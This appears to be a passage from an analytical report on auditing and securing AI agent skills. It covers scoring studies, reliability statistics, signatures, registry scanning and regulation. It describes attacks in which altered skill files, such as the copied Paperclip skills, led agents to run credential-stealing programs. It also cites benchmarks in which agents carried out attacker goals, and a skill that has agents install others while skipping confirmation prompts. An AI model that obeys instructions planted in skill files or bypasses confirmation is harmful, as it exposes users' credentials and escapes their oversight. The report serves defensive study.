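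1. The skill faces four technical tests. It must not crash in more than 20% of runs or depend on software that conflicts. Its SKILL.md must follow the format. Its scripts must not contain endless loops or random steps that make results impossible to reproduce. It must also be free of certain security holes, such as running unchecked text as code. A single failure means rejection and ends the audit.
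2. The system scores the skill's files from 0 to 100 on 25 criteria. This is the static score.
3. The agent uses the skill on three, five or seven test inputs, with more inputs for more complex skills. Each output can earn 40 points for general qualities, such as correctness, and 60 for qualities that matter in its field. The average is the live score.
4. Skills in four of the five categories face four scientific tests. They must not invent citations, sample sizes or statistical results. They must not make diagnoses, and they must include any necessary medical disclaimers. They must avoid basic errors of method, such as treating a correlation as a cause. Any code they produce must work. Again, one failure means rejection.
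5. The system calculates the final score as 0.4 × static score + 0.6 × live score.

The final score determines the outcome:

| Final score | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| 85 or more | Production Ready |
| 75 to 84 | Limited Release |
| 60 to 74 | Beta Only |
| Below 60 | Reject |

Suppose a skill for searching medical literature has a static score of 82 and a live score of 71. Its final score is 0.4 × 82 + 0.6 × 71 = 75.4, so it qualifies for a limited release. If its live score were 69, the final score would be 74.2 and the skill would be "Beta Only". If one of its test outputs contained a fabricated citation, the system would reject the skill whatever its score.

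Without the gate, a fabricated citation might make almost no difference. A skill might have a final score of 90 after five test inputs. If a fabricated citation lowered the score of one output by 20 points, the live score would fall by 4 points and the final score by 2.4. The skill would still be "Production Ready", with 87.6 points.

The lowest-scoring skill in the study was funding-trend-forecaster, which presented made-up data as real. It failed the tests for scientific integrity and working code, and the experts gave it an average of 40.0. Another rejected skill, bibliography, contained no executable code and failed all four technical tests. One expert gave it no score because they considered scoring it pointless, and the other gave it 59.6, so on scores alone it was 0.4 points short of "Beta Only".

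Of the 12 skills with a final verdict of "Reject", seven failed a gate and the other five scored too low. The gates also caused some of the largest disagreements with the experts, who gave much higher scores to several skills that the system rejected. Some of these were text-only skills for designing research protocols. The system failed them on operational stability, a test that makes more sense for software than for written instructions.

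### The test against expert reviewers

Hou and colleagues tested MedSkillAudit on 75 skills, 15 from each of five categories: evidence review, protocol design, data analysis, academic writing and "other". Two experts gave every skill a score and a release category, and flagged any they considered high-risk. The "Expert 1" ratings came from two people, because a colleague took over after the 45th skill.

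The final verdicts were 17 "Production Ready", 15 "Limited Release", 31 "Beta Only" and 12 "Reject", so 57.3% of the skills fell below the level for a limited release. That figure depends partly on how the researchers settled disagreements. When the experts were more than one category apart, as they were for 19 skills, the researchers chose the lower category. The experts disagreed about all 12 rejected skills, so no skill got "Reject" from both.

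The researchers used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) to measure how closely the reviewers' scores agreed. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen, 2019) describes the ICC as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. Here, that is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the skills rather than from differences between reviewers or chance. An ICC of 1 means the reviewers give identical scores. Below 0.5, reviewers and chance account for more of the variation than the skills do.

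Suppose one expert gives three skills 50, 70 and 90 points. If a second expert gives them 52, 69 and 91, the ICC is above 0.99. If the second expert gives them 75, 62 and 80, the two still agree on which skill is best, but the ICC is only 0.28.

The ICC between the two experts in the study was 0.300. Their scores for the same skill differed by 13.8 points on average, and in one case by 50.6.

Such low agreement is common when scientists judge each other's work. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies and found an average agreement of 0.34. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) found agreement between 0.18 and 0.29 for individual reviewers of grant applications at four Norwegian funders.

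### Whether the system beats a human reviewer

The ICC between MedSkillAudit's scores and the experts' average was 0.449, higher than the 0.300 between the experts. Hou and colleagues conclude that the system could serve as a first check before human review. The full results are more mixed:

| Measure of agreement | Between the two experts | Between the system and the experts' joint verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
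| ICC for scores | 0.300 | 0.449 |
| Weighted kappa for release categories | 0.270 | 0.215 |
| Same category | 37.3% | 29.3% |
| Same or neighbouring category | 74.7% | 82.7% |

The comparison of ICCs gives the system an advantage. Each expert was compared with one other person, but the system was compared with the average of two people, which is easier to match because some of their errors cancel out. A third expert as good as the first two would also agree better with the average than with either of them.

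The size of this advantage can be estimated by treating each score as a true value plus a random error. Let the variance of one expert's scores be 1. With an ICC of 0.300, true differences between skills account for 0.3 of the variance and errors for 0.7. Averaging two experts halves the error variance to 0.35, so the average has a total variance of 0.65. A third expert's scores have only the true part, 0.3, in common with the average. Their correlation is therefore:

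0.3 / √(1 × 0.65) ≈ 0.37

The system's 0.449 is still higher, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.250 to 0.610, so the system could be better than a third expert, equally good, or worse.

The same correction removes most of the system's advantage in the size of disagreements. If two experts differ by 13.8 points on average, a third expert would differ from the mean of their two scores by about 12.0 points. The study's other figures imply that the system differed from that mean by about 11.4 points.

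This problem also affects other studies of models as judges. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examined three benchmarks where language models rate code or descriptions of code. It compared each human rater with the combined ratings of the others, so that humans and models were measured against the same kind of target. The best models from the original studies then scored below the human baseline overall.

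A company that wants to replace a reviewer with a model needs a more direct test. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) leaves out one human at a time and checks whether that person or the model agrees better with the remaining humans. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method so that it works even when different people rate different items. This version needs at least three human ratings per item, and about 100 items are often enough. The medical study had two ratings for each of 75 skills, which is too few ratings per skill for this test.

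Omar and colleagues tried their test on 201 combinations of a model and a dataset. The models passed in 35.3% of them, or 47.3% when each model used its best prompting method. Whether a model could replace a person depended mainly on the task, so success in grading one kind of skill is weak evidence of success in grading another.

MedSkillAudit agreed with the experts' joint verdict on release categories less than the two experts agreed with each other. These categories matter most to a company deciding what to publish. Weighted kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance and gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.215 between the system and the joint verdict and 0.270 between the two experts.

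The system came within one category more often than the experts did, but that is easy with only four categories. An auditor who answered "Limited Release" every time would have come within one category for 84.0% of the skills, slightly more than the system's 82.7%. Answering "Beta Only" every time would have matched the exact category for 41.3%, compared with the system's 29.3%. An auditor who always gives the same answer has a kappa of 0.

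### Disagreement about academic writing

Agreement also varied between categories. For academic writing, the ICC between the system and the experts was −0.567, which means the system tended to give lower scores to the skills the experts preferred. With only 15 skills in the category, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.890 to −0.040.

Hou and colleagues attribute this to the scoring criteria. The system deducted points for regular paragraph structure and cautious scientific phrasing as signs of AI writing, but the experts saw both as features of good scientific prose. It also penalised long outputs as inefficient, although a scientific manuscript often has to be long. The researchers add that the experts may have judged the skills by their best outputs, while the system tested them on varied inputs and could find less obvious failures.

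This explanation may account for the reversed ranking, but it doesn't fit the averages well. If the system had mainly been penalizing good writing, it should have scored these skills lower than the experts did, but it scored them 3.1 points higher on average. The experts' average of 62.7 was itself the lowest for any category.

The experts' verdicts were also an unreliable standard here, because the experts disagreed about the release category of all 15 skills. One reason may be that the reviewer changed. Judging by the skills' numbers, the colleague who took over as "Expert 1" seems to have rated the academic writing and "other" skills. The experts disagreed about 28 of the 30 skills in those two categories, compared with 20 of the 45 in the rest.

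The abstract could also mislead readers about protocol design, which it describes as the category with the strongest agreement between system and experts (ICC 0.551). In the paper's detailed results, 0.551 is the ICC for evidence review, and the ICC for protocol design is only 0.232.

The two experts chose the same release category for 14 of the 15 protocol design skills, so even an ICC of 0.232 does not mean that these skills were unusually hard to judge. All 15 had average scores between 80.0 and 90.7. When skills are this similar, even small errors make up a large share of the variation, which lowers the ICC. Hesselberg and colleagues found the same effect at one Norwegian funder, where reviewers' scores were closest together but the ICC was the lowest of the four. An audit report should therefore give the typical difference between experts' scores in points as well as the ICC.

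### What domain-specific criteria add

General software criteria can reward the wrong behaviour in a scientific skill. When Hou and colleagues audited a skill for analysing gene activity, they found three such cases:

- One criterion penalised the skill for stopping when it received invalid input. In scientific work, stopping at a malformed sample label is correct, because continuing could corrupt the results.
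- Another rewarded software for correcting unclear input automatically. In a statistical analysis, a wrong guess could change the result without anyone noticing.
- A third rewarded error messages in ordinary prose. An agent that runs a script needs structured error codes that it can process.

Version 1.1.0 of MedSkillAudit has special rules to correct such mistakes for protocol design and data analysis, but none for academic writing. The researchers have not yet tested this version in a controlled experiment.

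Domain-specific criteria can also catch faults such as the gene skill's species mismatch, but the medical study does not measure how much they improve an audit, because the researchers did not run the same audit without them. The experts used the same scoring criteria as the system, so their agreement with it can show whether the system applied the criteria as people do, but not whether the criteria predict which skills will cause problems in use.

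Results also depend on which people set the standard. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one model's ratings of 1,600 summaries with ratings from three experts and five crowdworkers. The correlations were between 0.43 and 0.61 with the experts, but only between 0.03 and 0.07 with the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' ratings weren't random, because their combined ratings were reliable. An audit report that claims agreement with "human reviewers" should therefore state who the reviewers were. For the expense skill, they should include someone from the finance department.

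### Setting a pass mark when experts disagree

MedSkillAudit's "Limited Release" category is ten points wide, and the experts' scores differed by 13.8 points on average. A skill's category can therefore depend on who reviews it. Based on the reported differences, a single expert's score has a typical error of about 13 points.

More reviewers reduce this error, but slowly. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k reviewers:

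k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

The table applies it to an ICC of 0.300. The last column assumes that errors follow a bell curve.

| Reviewers | Reliability of their average | Chance that a skill that deserves 80 scores below 75 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.30 | 35% |
| 2 | 0.46 | 30% |
| 7 | 0.75 | 16% |

Researchers often treat 0.75 as the threshold for good reliability. Few companies could afford to have seven experts review every skill. Hesselberg and colleagues estimated that the Norwegian funders would need even more reviewers, eight to 14 per application, and considered this impractical.

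Training reviewers to be equally strict may not help much. Among the grant reviewers, correcting for each person's general leniency or strictness would have reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement came from how particular reviewers judged particular applications. Hesselberg and colleagues expect a larger but still small improvement from clearer criteria and scored examples for comparison. The medical experts had no joint practice session before they started, and Hou and colleagues plan to hold one before future studies.

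Using a model as the reviewer doesn't remove the problem. In *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents*, the strictest and most lenient models differed by 1.5 points out of 10. That would be 15 points on a 100-point scale, enough to move a skill from "Production Ready" to "Beta Only".

A company can allow for this uncertainty by sending skills that score near a cut-off to another reviewer. Scores of 75.4 and 74.2 are too close to justify releasing only one of the two skills.

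Gates work best when they test facts that someone can check, such as whether a cited paper exists. Reviewers would often disagree about whether a skill is "high-risk", as the medical experts did. Of the 12 rejected skills, the two experts agreed that three were high-risk and four were not, but they disagreed about the other five.

The expense skill could have three gates of this kind: every amount in the report must match a receipt, the hotel limit must match the company's current policy, and the agent must not send the report to anyone. A reviewer could still score the skill for clarity and efficiency, and the author could use those scores to decide what to improve first.

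## What an approval covers and when it lapses

Suppose the expense skill passes its gates and the finance department approves it on 1 October. The department could record the approval against the skill's name, against a version number such as 1.2, or against the exact files that the auditor tested. Only the last option lets anyone check later that employees are using those same files.

An approval tied to a skill's name covers whatever the owner currently publishes under that name. A version number is more precise, but the author chooses it and, on many registries, can later attach it to different files. Red Hat (2026) warned in August that Claude Code plug-ins, which can bundle skills with other extensions, were updated without a fixed version or a check of their contents. Where users can pin a plug-in to one version, the harness still has to check the pin. Constantin (2026) reported in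 *Plugin4Shell* in September that several coding agents did not verify pinned plug-in versions.

### The copied Paperclip skills

In July 2026 an attacker changed the files of several popular skills without changing their names. The security company Zenity described the case in August in *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*. On 2 July someone copied the public code of Paperclip, an AI tool, into a GitHub account with a nearly identical name. The copied skills were on skills.sh by 5 July, and their files still matched the originals. Malicious code entered the surrounding repository on 6 July. On 11 July the attacker altered the skills themselves, adding setup instructions that led agents to run a program that stole passwords and access keys.

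An auditor who read the skill files on 5 July would have found nothing wrong. Approval by name would still have applied six days later, when the skills contained instructions to steal credentials.

The altered skills were among the trending skills on skills.sh throughout July, and by 2 August the site showed more than 1.7 million installs for the whole family. Zenity Labs does not know how many people lost credentials, and the install total cannot be used as a count of victims. The site counts installs rather than people, and the total combines several skills that refer to one another. Six of them were on the trending list on 11 July. If everyone had installed all six together, 1.7 million installs would mean about 280,000 installations of the set, and one person or automated system could account for many of those. Some installs also came before the skills changed, and later installs led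 to theft only if the malicious program ran.

The same attacker uploaded two malicious packages to PyPI, the Python registry. Researchers spotted the first in under two hours and the second within one. The altered skills stayed on skills.sh for about three weeks, until Zenity reported them. Vercel and GitHub then removed them within 12 hours. Removal did not delete the copies already on users' computers. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, users have to delete those themselves.

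### What a digest and a signature prove

A cryptographic digest is a checksum that is extremely hard to forge. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a 64-character code. Changing the hotel limit in the travel policy from 150 to 180 euros would produce a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to create a second file with the same code. For a folder, a program can compute a digest for every file, list the digests beside the file names, and then compute a digest of the list.

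If the finance department keeps the digest from the audit, anyone can compute the digest of an installed copy and compare the two. A match shows that the installed files are the ones the auditor tested. A digest recorded on 5 July for one of the copied Paperclip skills would have stopped matching once the attacker changed that skill's folder.

A digital signature shows who published the files, which a digest alone cannot do, provided that the user knows which key belongs to the publisher. The publisher computes the signature from the files' digest with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A certificate links the public key to a person or organisation. A valid signature shows that the files have not changed since the holder of the private key signed them. If Paperclip's real developers had signed their skills, a user who insisted on their signature could have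 rejected the copies even on 5 July, when the contents were still harmless.

NVIDIA signs its public skills in a format designed for AI models. NVIDIA's model software already compares checksums when it downloads files, and *Model Signature Verification* describes the signature as a separate check that complements them. A skill's signature covers the whole folder, including scripts and reference documents. For production use, NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* recommends a strict check that fails if anyone has added a file since the signing.

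Neither a digest nor a signature shows that a skill is safe, as NVIDIA itself states. Metere (2026) explains in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* that a signature records someone's endorsement of a skill but doesn't show whether the skill behaves as described. If the finance department signed the expense skill with the wrong hotel limit, every copy would pass the signature check and apply the wrong limit.

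### How NVIDIA releases a skill

A signature is more useful when the publisher signs only what reviewers have approved. NVIDIA therefore puts signing near the end of its release procedure:

1. The author gives the skill a narrow purpose, declares the permissions it needs and supplies test tasks.
2. The team scans the skill and runs live trials. It fixes serious security findings or records why it accepts them. A skill that does not improve an agent's work is not ready, whatever its security results.
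3. The author completes a skill card, a short document for the people who will decide whether to use the skill.
4. The team signs the exact folder that passed review and publishes the signature with it.
5. The team checks the published copy against the signature before announcing the release.

The last two steps guard against ordinary mistakes as well as attacks. A developer might correct one line after the review, or upload a folder from the wrong branch. NVIDIA's *Release Checklist* also asks the team to publish the evaluation report, the test tasks and the known limitations, so users can see what the approval is based on.

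The signature covers more files than the security scan, which skips saved results, old versions and test data. A valid signature therefore does not mean the scanner examined every file.

The skill card states who is responsible for the skill, its purpose and intended users, what it produces, its known risks and which release the card describes. NVIDIA's *Write Skill Cards People Can Trust* advises against vague warnings such as "The skill could make mistakes." A better warning describes the mistake and what to do about it. For the expense skill, the card could warn that the agent will mark hotel bills wrongly if the company's limit has changed, and make the finance department responsible for checking the limit every quarter. By NVIDIA's test, someone who has not read the code should be able to tell from the finished card what the skill does and produces, who is responsible for it, what could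 go wrong and what evidence supports the release. Because the author writes the card, the reviewer still has to compare it with the files.

### Changes that undo an approval

A signature check detects changes to the signed files, but many changes alter only what those files depend on, and the check misses them.

| Change | Example for the expense skill | Does a signature check detect it? | What to repeat |
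| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone edits a file | A colleague adds a step to SKILL.md | Yes | Review the edit, and run a live trial if it affects a rule, a script or the description |
| A dependency changes | The script installs a newer version of a library that reads receipts | Not if the library is outside the folder | Scan the library and test the script, then run a live trial if the output differs |
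| The skill fetches different content from the web | The travel policy is on a web page, and someone rewrites it | No | Review the page, and run a live trial if its instructions differ |
| A fact changes | The company raises its hotel limit, but nobody updates the skill | No | Correct the file, then run live trials with and without travel |
| The company adopts a new model | Employees move from Claude Fable 5.1 to 5.2 | No | Run a live trial |
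| A user installs another skill | An invoice skill has a similar description | No | Run a live trial with both skills installed |

Edits to skills are common. *Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traced the histories of 7,959 SKILL.md files and found that at least 40% had been revised, with a median of less than three days between successive versions. Of 2,608 revised skills, 55% had gained or lost a rule or a step between their first and last versions. An AI agent or bot had left traces in 37.6% of the edits, a slightly smaller share than for other changes in the same repositories.

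Wang and colleagues also built 80 tasks, each relevant to a rule that an author had added to a skill. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the required action in 62% of the tasks with the old version of the skill and 81% with the new one. When an author had changed only prose or examples, four small models followed the skill's existing rules about as often as before (a difference of 1.7 percentage points). An auditor could therefore run live trials only for edits to rules, scripts and descriptions, and just read the other edits. A company also does not need to audit every edit, because it can keep the approved version and audit only the next one it wants to adopt.

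An auditor should test a new version both on the tasks it is meant to fix and on tasks whose results should stay the same. In *Agent Skills Under Change*, Yuan, Jia and colleagues (2026) had a model maintain skills through four series of 16 updates. When the model rewrote the whole skill each time, 56 of the 64 versions were correct. All eight failures came from a single mistake, which carried over from one version to the next and into a saved copy meant for undoing bad updates. A check of only the latest change would have missed it. So if the company raises its hotel limit, the auditor should also test a month without travel.

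**Changes on the web** can happen without anyone touching the skill. The marketplace in *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026) tests its skills' connections to outside services every six hours. If a service removes a field or changes its type, the marketplace flags the connection for re-verification. If a connection fails completely, the marketplace removes the skill from search results until someone verifies it again. This kind of check works well for changes in format, but it would probably miss a travel policy's limit rising from 150 to 180 euros if the layout stayed the same.

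**A new model** can change a skill's effect, because the model has to interpret the instructions. But Wang and colleagues' results suggest that some of the earlier evidence still applies. Older and newer models from the same family responded similarly to an added rule, and any average difference between generations was probably less than about a fifth of the rule's effect. The comparison covered small open models and three versions of Claude Sonnet, all answering single requests that called for a specific command, file or name. It did not test whether a new model would apply a vague instruction the same way or refuse a harmful one. A company that changes models could start with a short live trial and run the full set only if the results differ.

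**Adding another skill** requires testing the combinations it creates. The number of new combinations is manageable if the company adds skills one at a time, since a 21st skill creates only 20 new pairs.

### When the approved version is not the one running

An agent can also run old code after a company has approved and installed a new version. *SkillLifeBench* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recreated this problem with a real update to an OpenClaw skill that packages other skills for publication. The old version included private version-control files in the package, and the new version left them out. In one test, the harness had kept a reference to the old code in memory. Its records showed that it had selected the new version, but the old code ran and put the private files in the package. The package also contained a correct copy of the document the user had asked for, so checking only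 that document would not have revealed the error.

The same mismatch occurred in 12 of 36 runs after updates. The researchers deliberately made the harness reuse old references in those 12 runs, so the figure doesn't estimate how common the mismatch is in practice. In the other 24, the harness looked up or verified the version again before running it, and the new code ran every time. An operator therefore needs to check the digest of the code that actually runs, or restart the harness after an update.

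A company cannot rely on the agent to notice such problems. Zhang and colleagues gave 14 models 60 tasks in which the agent could inspect and change the skills it used. GPT-5.6-Sol finished the work without causing the harm in 96.7% of these tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in only 56.7%, although both had scored 82.0% on a separate set of attacks. Across all the models, agents completed a task 651 times, and in 103 of those they also did what the attacker wanted.

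### Whether controls during use matter more

Because an approval can lapse in so many ways, a security team might prefer to spend its money on controls that apply while skills are in use. These can restrict an agent to certain files and network addresses, block particular actions or ask a person to confirm them. NVIDIA markets its own skills as reviewed, but it also develops software that provides such controls, including OpenShell, which runs agents in an isolated environment.

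Controls apply to what an agent is doing now, with the current model, files and web pages, so they can stop harm that did not exist when the audit was done. If a company had allowed its agents to connect only to approved addresses, the altered Paperclip skills could have read its access keys but would have had trouble sending them to the attacker. Controls also cover software that an agent chooses to install mid-task. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) quotes Alon Hertz, one of the researchers who investigated such installations, who found that agents trust vendors' documentation without question, as do the people supervising them. An audit of the skill would not cover a package that the agent found this way.

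But no file or network rule would stop the expense skill from applying the wrong hotel limit, because the agent is supposed to read the policy and mark bills. Someone from the finance department could find the error in a minute by reading the file. Controls also cannot show whether a skill helps. A reviewer can examine instructions that an agent rarely follows, while a control cannot act on them until the agent follows them on somebody's computer.

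SkillLifeBench tested controls, but only on two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B. One control checked the agent's actions against what the user had authorised. Across 92 runs, it raised the share of runs in which the agent did the work without harm from 32% to 47%. In another 178 runs, based on an older set of attacks, that share rose from 67% to 72%, but successful attacks also rose, from 19 to 21. The control helped the agents finish more tasks but did not make them reliably safer.

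Restoring trusted code had a much larger effect. In 378 runs with altered or faulty skills, the share of useful and harmless results rose from 7% to 71%, and the number of harmful runs fell from 216 to zero. When nothing had been wrong, the success rate fell from 80% to 78%. The two controls faced different cases, so these figures do not show that restoration is better in general. Controls also need review, because a harness can restore the right files only if someone has already decided which files to trust. The study did not compare the cost of controls with the cost of an audit, so it cannot settle which is the better use of a limited budget.

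The security team is probably right to put controls first for preventing theft and destructive actions by skills that update themselves. An audit is out of date as soon as the files change, but a network restriction still applies. Controls offer little protection against wrong facts, poor methods and skills that make an agent worse, so the company has to rely on review for those.

Review can also reduce the number of requests for human approval. Metere, whose company develops security software for agents, argues that an unreviewed skill should need human approval for every action that the harness cannot undo, such as sending an email or deleting a file. But people who get too many of these requests start to approve them without reading them. Metere therefore proposes letting a reviewed skill take the actions its reviewers have approved and asking a person only about the others.

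Suppose each of the 400 monthly expense reports involves two such actions: replacing last month's summary and deleting temporary files. Without a review, employees would answer 800 requests a month. If an auditor had approved both actions for those particular files, employees would see a request only when the agent tried something else, such as emailing the report. If a colleague then edited the skill, it would have to pass verification again to keep those permissions.

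## Who is responsible for auditing a skill

When a company installs the expense skill from a public registry, several parties could have audited it. The author knows what the skill is for. The registry can compare it with thousands of others, and the agent's supplier controls the software that loads it. Only the company knows its own limit on hotel expenses. A regulator usually hears about a faulty skill after it has done harm, but can compel the others to act.

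### The author

A skill's author can describe its purpose, list the permissions it needs and write test tasks with less effort than anyone else, but many authors don't. Li, in the survey of changing skill libraries, cites a user comprehension study that found many skill descriptions omit what the skill produces or its limits, so users cannot know what to expect.

Skill authors have a reason to care about audits, because registries show the results to people deciding whether to install a skill. The same incentive can lead authors to improve the audit result without improving the skill. skills.sh's *Auditing Skills* is itself a skill that helps authors repair audit findings. If an auditor warns that a skill exposes the agent to outside content, *Auditing Skills* recommends adding a section with key phrases such as "treat as untrusted". For the expense skill, this could be a line telling the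 agent to ignore any instructions printed on a receipt. The line may well help, but the recommended procedure does not include a live trial to check. *Auditing Skills* also suggests labelling a tool as "first-party" and linking to its source, though a dishonest author can write that label too.

Even an honest author is a poor final reviewer, because a mistaken belief about the hotel limit will end up in the tests as well as the skill. Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise* guide therefore tells companies not to let authors review their own skills.

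### Registries

A registry's operators see every upload, new version and account's behaviour, which helps them recognise attacks. They can also look beyond the skill's own folder. In one study that Li cites, scanners had flagged 2,887 skill-repository pairs, but only 0.52% of the pairs, about 15, still looked malicious after the researchers considered the rest of each repository.

Skills.sh shows three outside audits for each skill. According to *Auditing Skills*, Gen focuses on hostile instructions and code, Socket on dependencies, and Snyk on passwords and outside content. Each gives a pass, a warning or a fail. Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh* explains that the site hides skills flagged as malicious from its search results and leaderboard. People can still open a flagged skill's page directly, but they see a warning before installation. The install command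 also shows the audit results before it installs a skill.

Under a stricter rule for the worst cases, described in Vercel's *About skills.sh*, the directory excludes a skill that fails every partner's audit. This rule is hard to trigger because the auditors can disagree about an obvious danger. On 29 March 2026, two of them examined a skill called "clawhub", which claimed to manage other skills, within two minutes of each other. It told Windows users to run a program from an untrusted zip file and Mac users to paste a script into their terminal. Gen Agent Trust Hub (2026) rated the skill critical and wrote "DO NOT USE". Socket's *clawhub* (2026) called it suspicious but gave it only a warning, so the skill had not failed every audit.

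Snyk argues that its own scanner is accurate enough to block malicious skills when authors submit them. It reports that its detectors for critical problems find 90% to 100% of confirmed malicious skills and raised no false alarms on the 100 most popular legitimate skills on skills.sh. But popular skills are not a random sample, and even in a random sample of 100, zero false alarms would be compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, or 18,000 skills in a catalogue of 600,000. Snyk also has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells security software. The three audits were already running in July, when the altered Paperclip skills spent weeks on the skills.sh trending list.

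ClawHub goes further and blocks downloads of skills that it judges malicious. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* lists the possible results. "Pass" means that the audit found no visible issue above low risk, "Review" means that the user should read the findings, and "Warn" means that the user should be extra cautious. Only "Malicious" comes with the instruction "Do not install." A separate risk level shows how much power the skill has when it works as intended. A skill that publishes articles through the user's account could be rated "Review" with medium risk even if it does exactly what it claims to do.

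Skills can change after they pass, so OpenClaw scans all active skills again every day. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, ClawHub can respond to a serious finding by hiding the skill, holding the author's future uploads for review or banning the account. Authors can appeal, and OpenClaw's *Security + Moderation* gives them a command for requesting a new scan. ClawHub does not repair other people's skills, so anyone who finds a vulnerability in a well-meant skill has to report it to the author, who may have stopped maintaining it.

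Between February and May 2026, Unit 42 found five malicious skills on ClawHub that the registry's screening had not blocked. After Unit 42 reported the skills, OpenClaw removed them and banned the accounts.

A registry loses users if it becomes known for malware, but it also gains from having many skills and easy installation. Some operators also publish their own skills. Vercel's find-skills, for example, has three million installs. Mondoo, another security scanner, flags it as "potentially malicious" because it encourages agents to install other skills with a setting that skips the confirmation prompt. This is a real weakness but not evidence of bad intent, and it is a good reason for Vercel to leave the auditing to outside companies.

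### The companies that supply the agents

Anthropic and OpenAI control the last step before a skill reaches a model, so they can block it wherever it came from. They also have a commercial reason to do so, because customers may blame the agent for what a skill made it do. Both now scan skills that customers upload to their office products.

| Service | If the result is doubtful | If the result is bad |
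| --- | --- | --- |
| skills.sh | Shows the warning before installation | Hides the skill from search and warns; excludes it if it fails every audit |
| ClawHub | Shows "Review" or "Warn" | Blocks the download |
| Claude, Enterprise plans | Shows a caution that the user must acknowledge | Blocks the skill unless an authorised person allows it |
| ChatGPT, for organisations | Asks the user to review more information | Blocks the skill |

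According to Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning*, most scans take one or two minutes and cost nothing extra. Scanning is on by default for Enterprise organisations that had not chosen a setting before 2 October 2026. An owner or someone with a similar role can select "Allow anyway" for a blocked skill. This choice covers only that version, and Anthropic scans the next one. It also removes the banner warning of malicious content for everyone who has access to the skill, including employees who open it later.

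The scan does not cover skills that an organisation already had when it turned the scan on, skills that users create with Claude, or skills uploaded through Anthropic's API. It is also unavailable to organisations that manage their own encryption keys, allow no data retention or follow the US rules for health records. Many of these organisations chose these settings because their data is sensitive, so some of the customers with the most to lose have to rely entirely on their own review.

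The scan also looks only for deliberate malice, one of the four kinds of fault described earlier. Anthropic warns that a pass "isn't a guarantee that a skill is safe in every respect".

OpenAI's *Skills in ChatGPT* describes a similar scan, which runs before an uploaded skill becomes available. OpenAI tells organisations that the scan should not replace their own review. Administrators can decide who may upload skills, who may share them and who may install them for colleagues. They can also see each skill's owner and how often people have used it in the past 30 days, which helps them decide what to review first. These permissions cover ChatGPT, and OpenAI may govern skills in Codex separately. OpenAI gives software developers stricter advice, telling them to treat skills as "privileged code and instructions" and to require approval for actions with serious effects.

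### The organisation that installs the skill

The company that uses a skill has the most to lose from it, and only that company knows which model, harness and other skills its employees have. But it may not know that they have installed the skill. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, points out that developers can add skills to a folder on their own computers without a central record, and that other employees can add them on claude.ai with one click. A company therefore has to start by listing the skills in use. Anthropic recommends recording each skill's purpose, owner, version, dependencies and latest test results.

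Anthropic's guide then sets out a review in eight steps. The reviewer reads every file, runs the scripts in an isolated environment and looks for instructions that hide actions from the user. The remaining steps are to check network connections, stored passwords, the tools the skill tells Claude to use, where web links lead, and any way data could leave the company. In the guide's table of warning signs, any script is a "high" concern. The expense skill therefore needs close attention, but so does almost every skill that automates something. A high rating alone is not enough reason to reject a skill.

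Anthropic separately asks companies to test whether a skill triggers on the right requests, works both alone and beside other skills, gets Claude to follow its instructions and produces good results. Authors should supply three to five sample requests, and the company should try them on every model it uses. That many requests can expose a description that is far too broad, but they are much too few to show a modest gain in performance.

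A company can also block skills that a registry only warns about. Vercel lets other software request the audit results for any skill on skills.sh, so a company's internal installation tool could refuse every skill that has failed even one audit.

Most companies shouldn't have to repeat the search for malware. If 1,000 companies install the same skill and each spends an hour looking for hidden instructions, they spend 1,000 hours on a question with the same answer for all of them. A registry can search once, and do it better, because it sees attacks on other skills. But each company still has to check its own facts, permissions and configuration, which no registry can do for it.

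### What law and standards require

The European Union adopted its AI Act and its Cyber Resilience Act in 2024, before the skill format existed, and neither names agent skills.

The AI Act regulates models and systems separately, and the most natural reading is that a skill is a component of a system. According to the Act's introductory text, AI models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further components, such as a user interface. A skill is not a model, because it has no weights. It is not obviously a system either, because the Act defines a system as something that infers outputs from the input it receives, and a folder of instructions cannot do that until a model reads it.

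Article 25 covers such components when they are part of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants. The system's provider needs a written agreement with any third party that supplies "tools, services, components, or processes" for it, so that the provider gets the information and access it needs to comply with the Act. The article exempts suppliers who publish their components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A recruitment company that builds an open-source skill from GitHub into its screening system would therefore remain responsible for the system, but could not use the article to demand information or access from the skill's author.

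The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products sold in the EU. It defines software as the part of an information system "which consists of computer code". The expense skill's script fits this definition, but a prose-only skill does not fit easily, even though its text can direct an agent to run the same commands. The Act is aimed at commercial products, so it would normally not cover an author who gives a skill away and earns nothing from it. A manufacturer must exercise due diligence over third-party components it builds into its product, including free ones. As adopted, most of the Act's duties apply from December 2027.

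In its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, the US standards agency NIST asks organisations to have policies for risks from "third-party software and data and other supply chain issues". That description fits a downloaded skill well, but the framework is voluntary.

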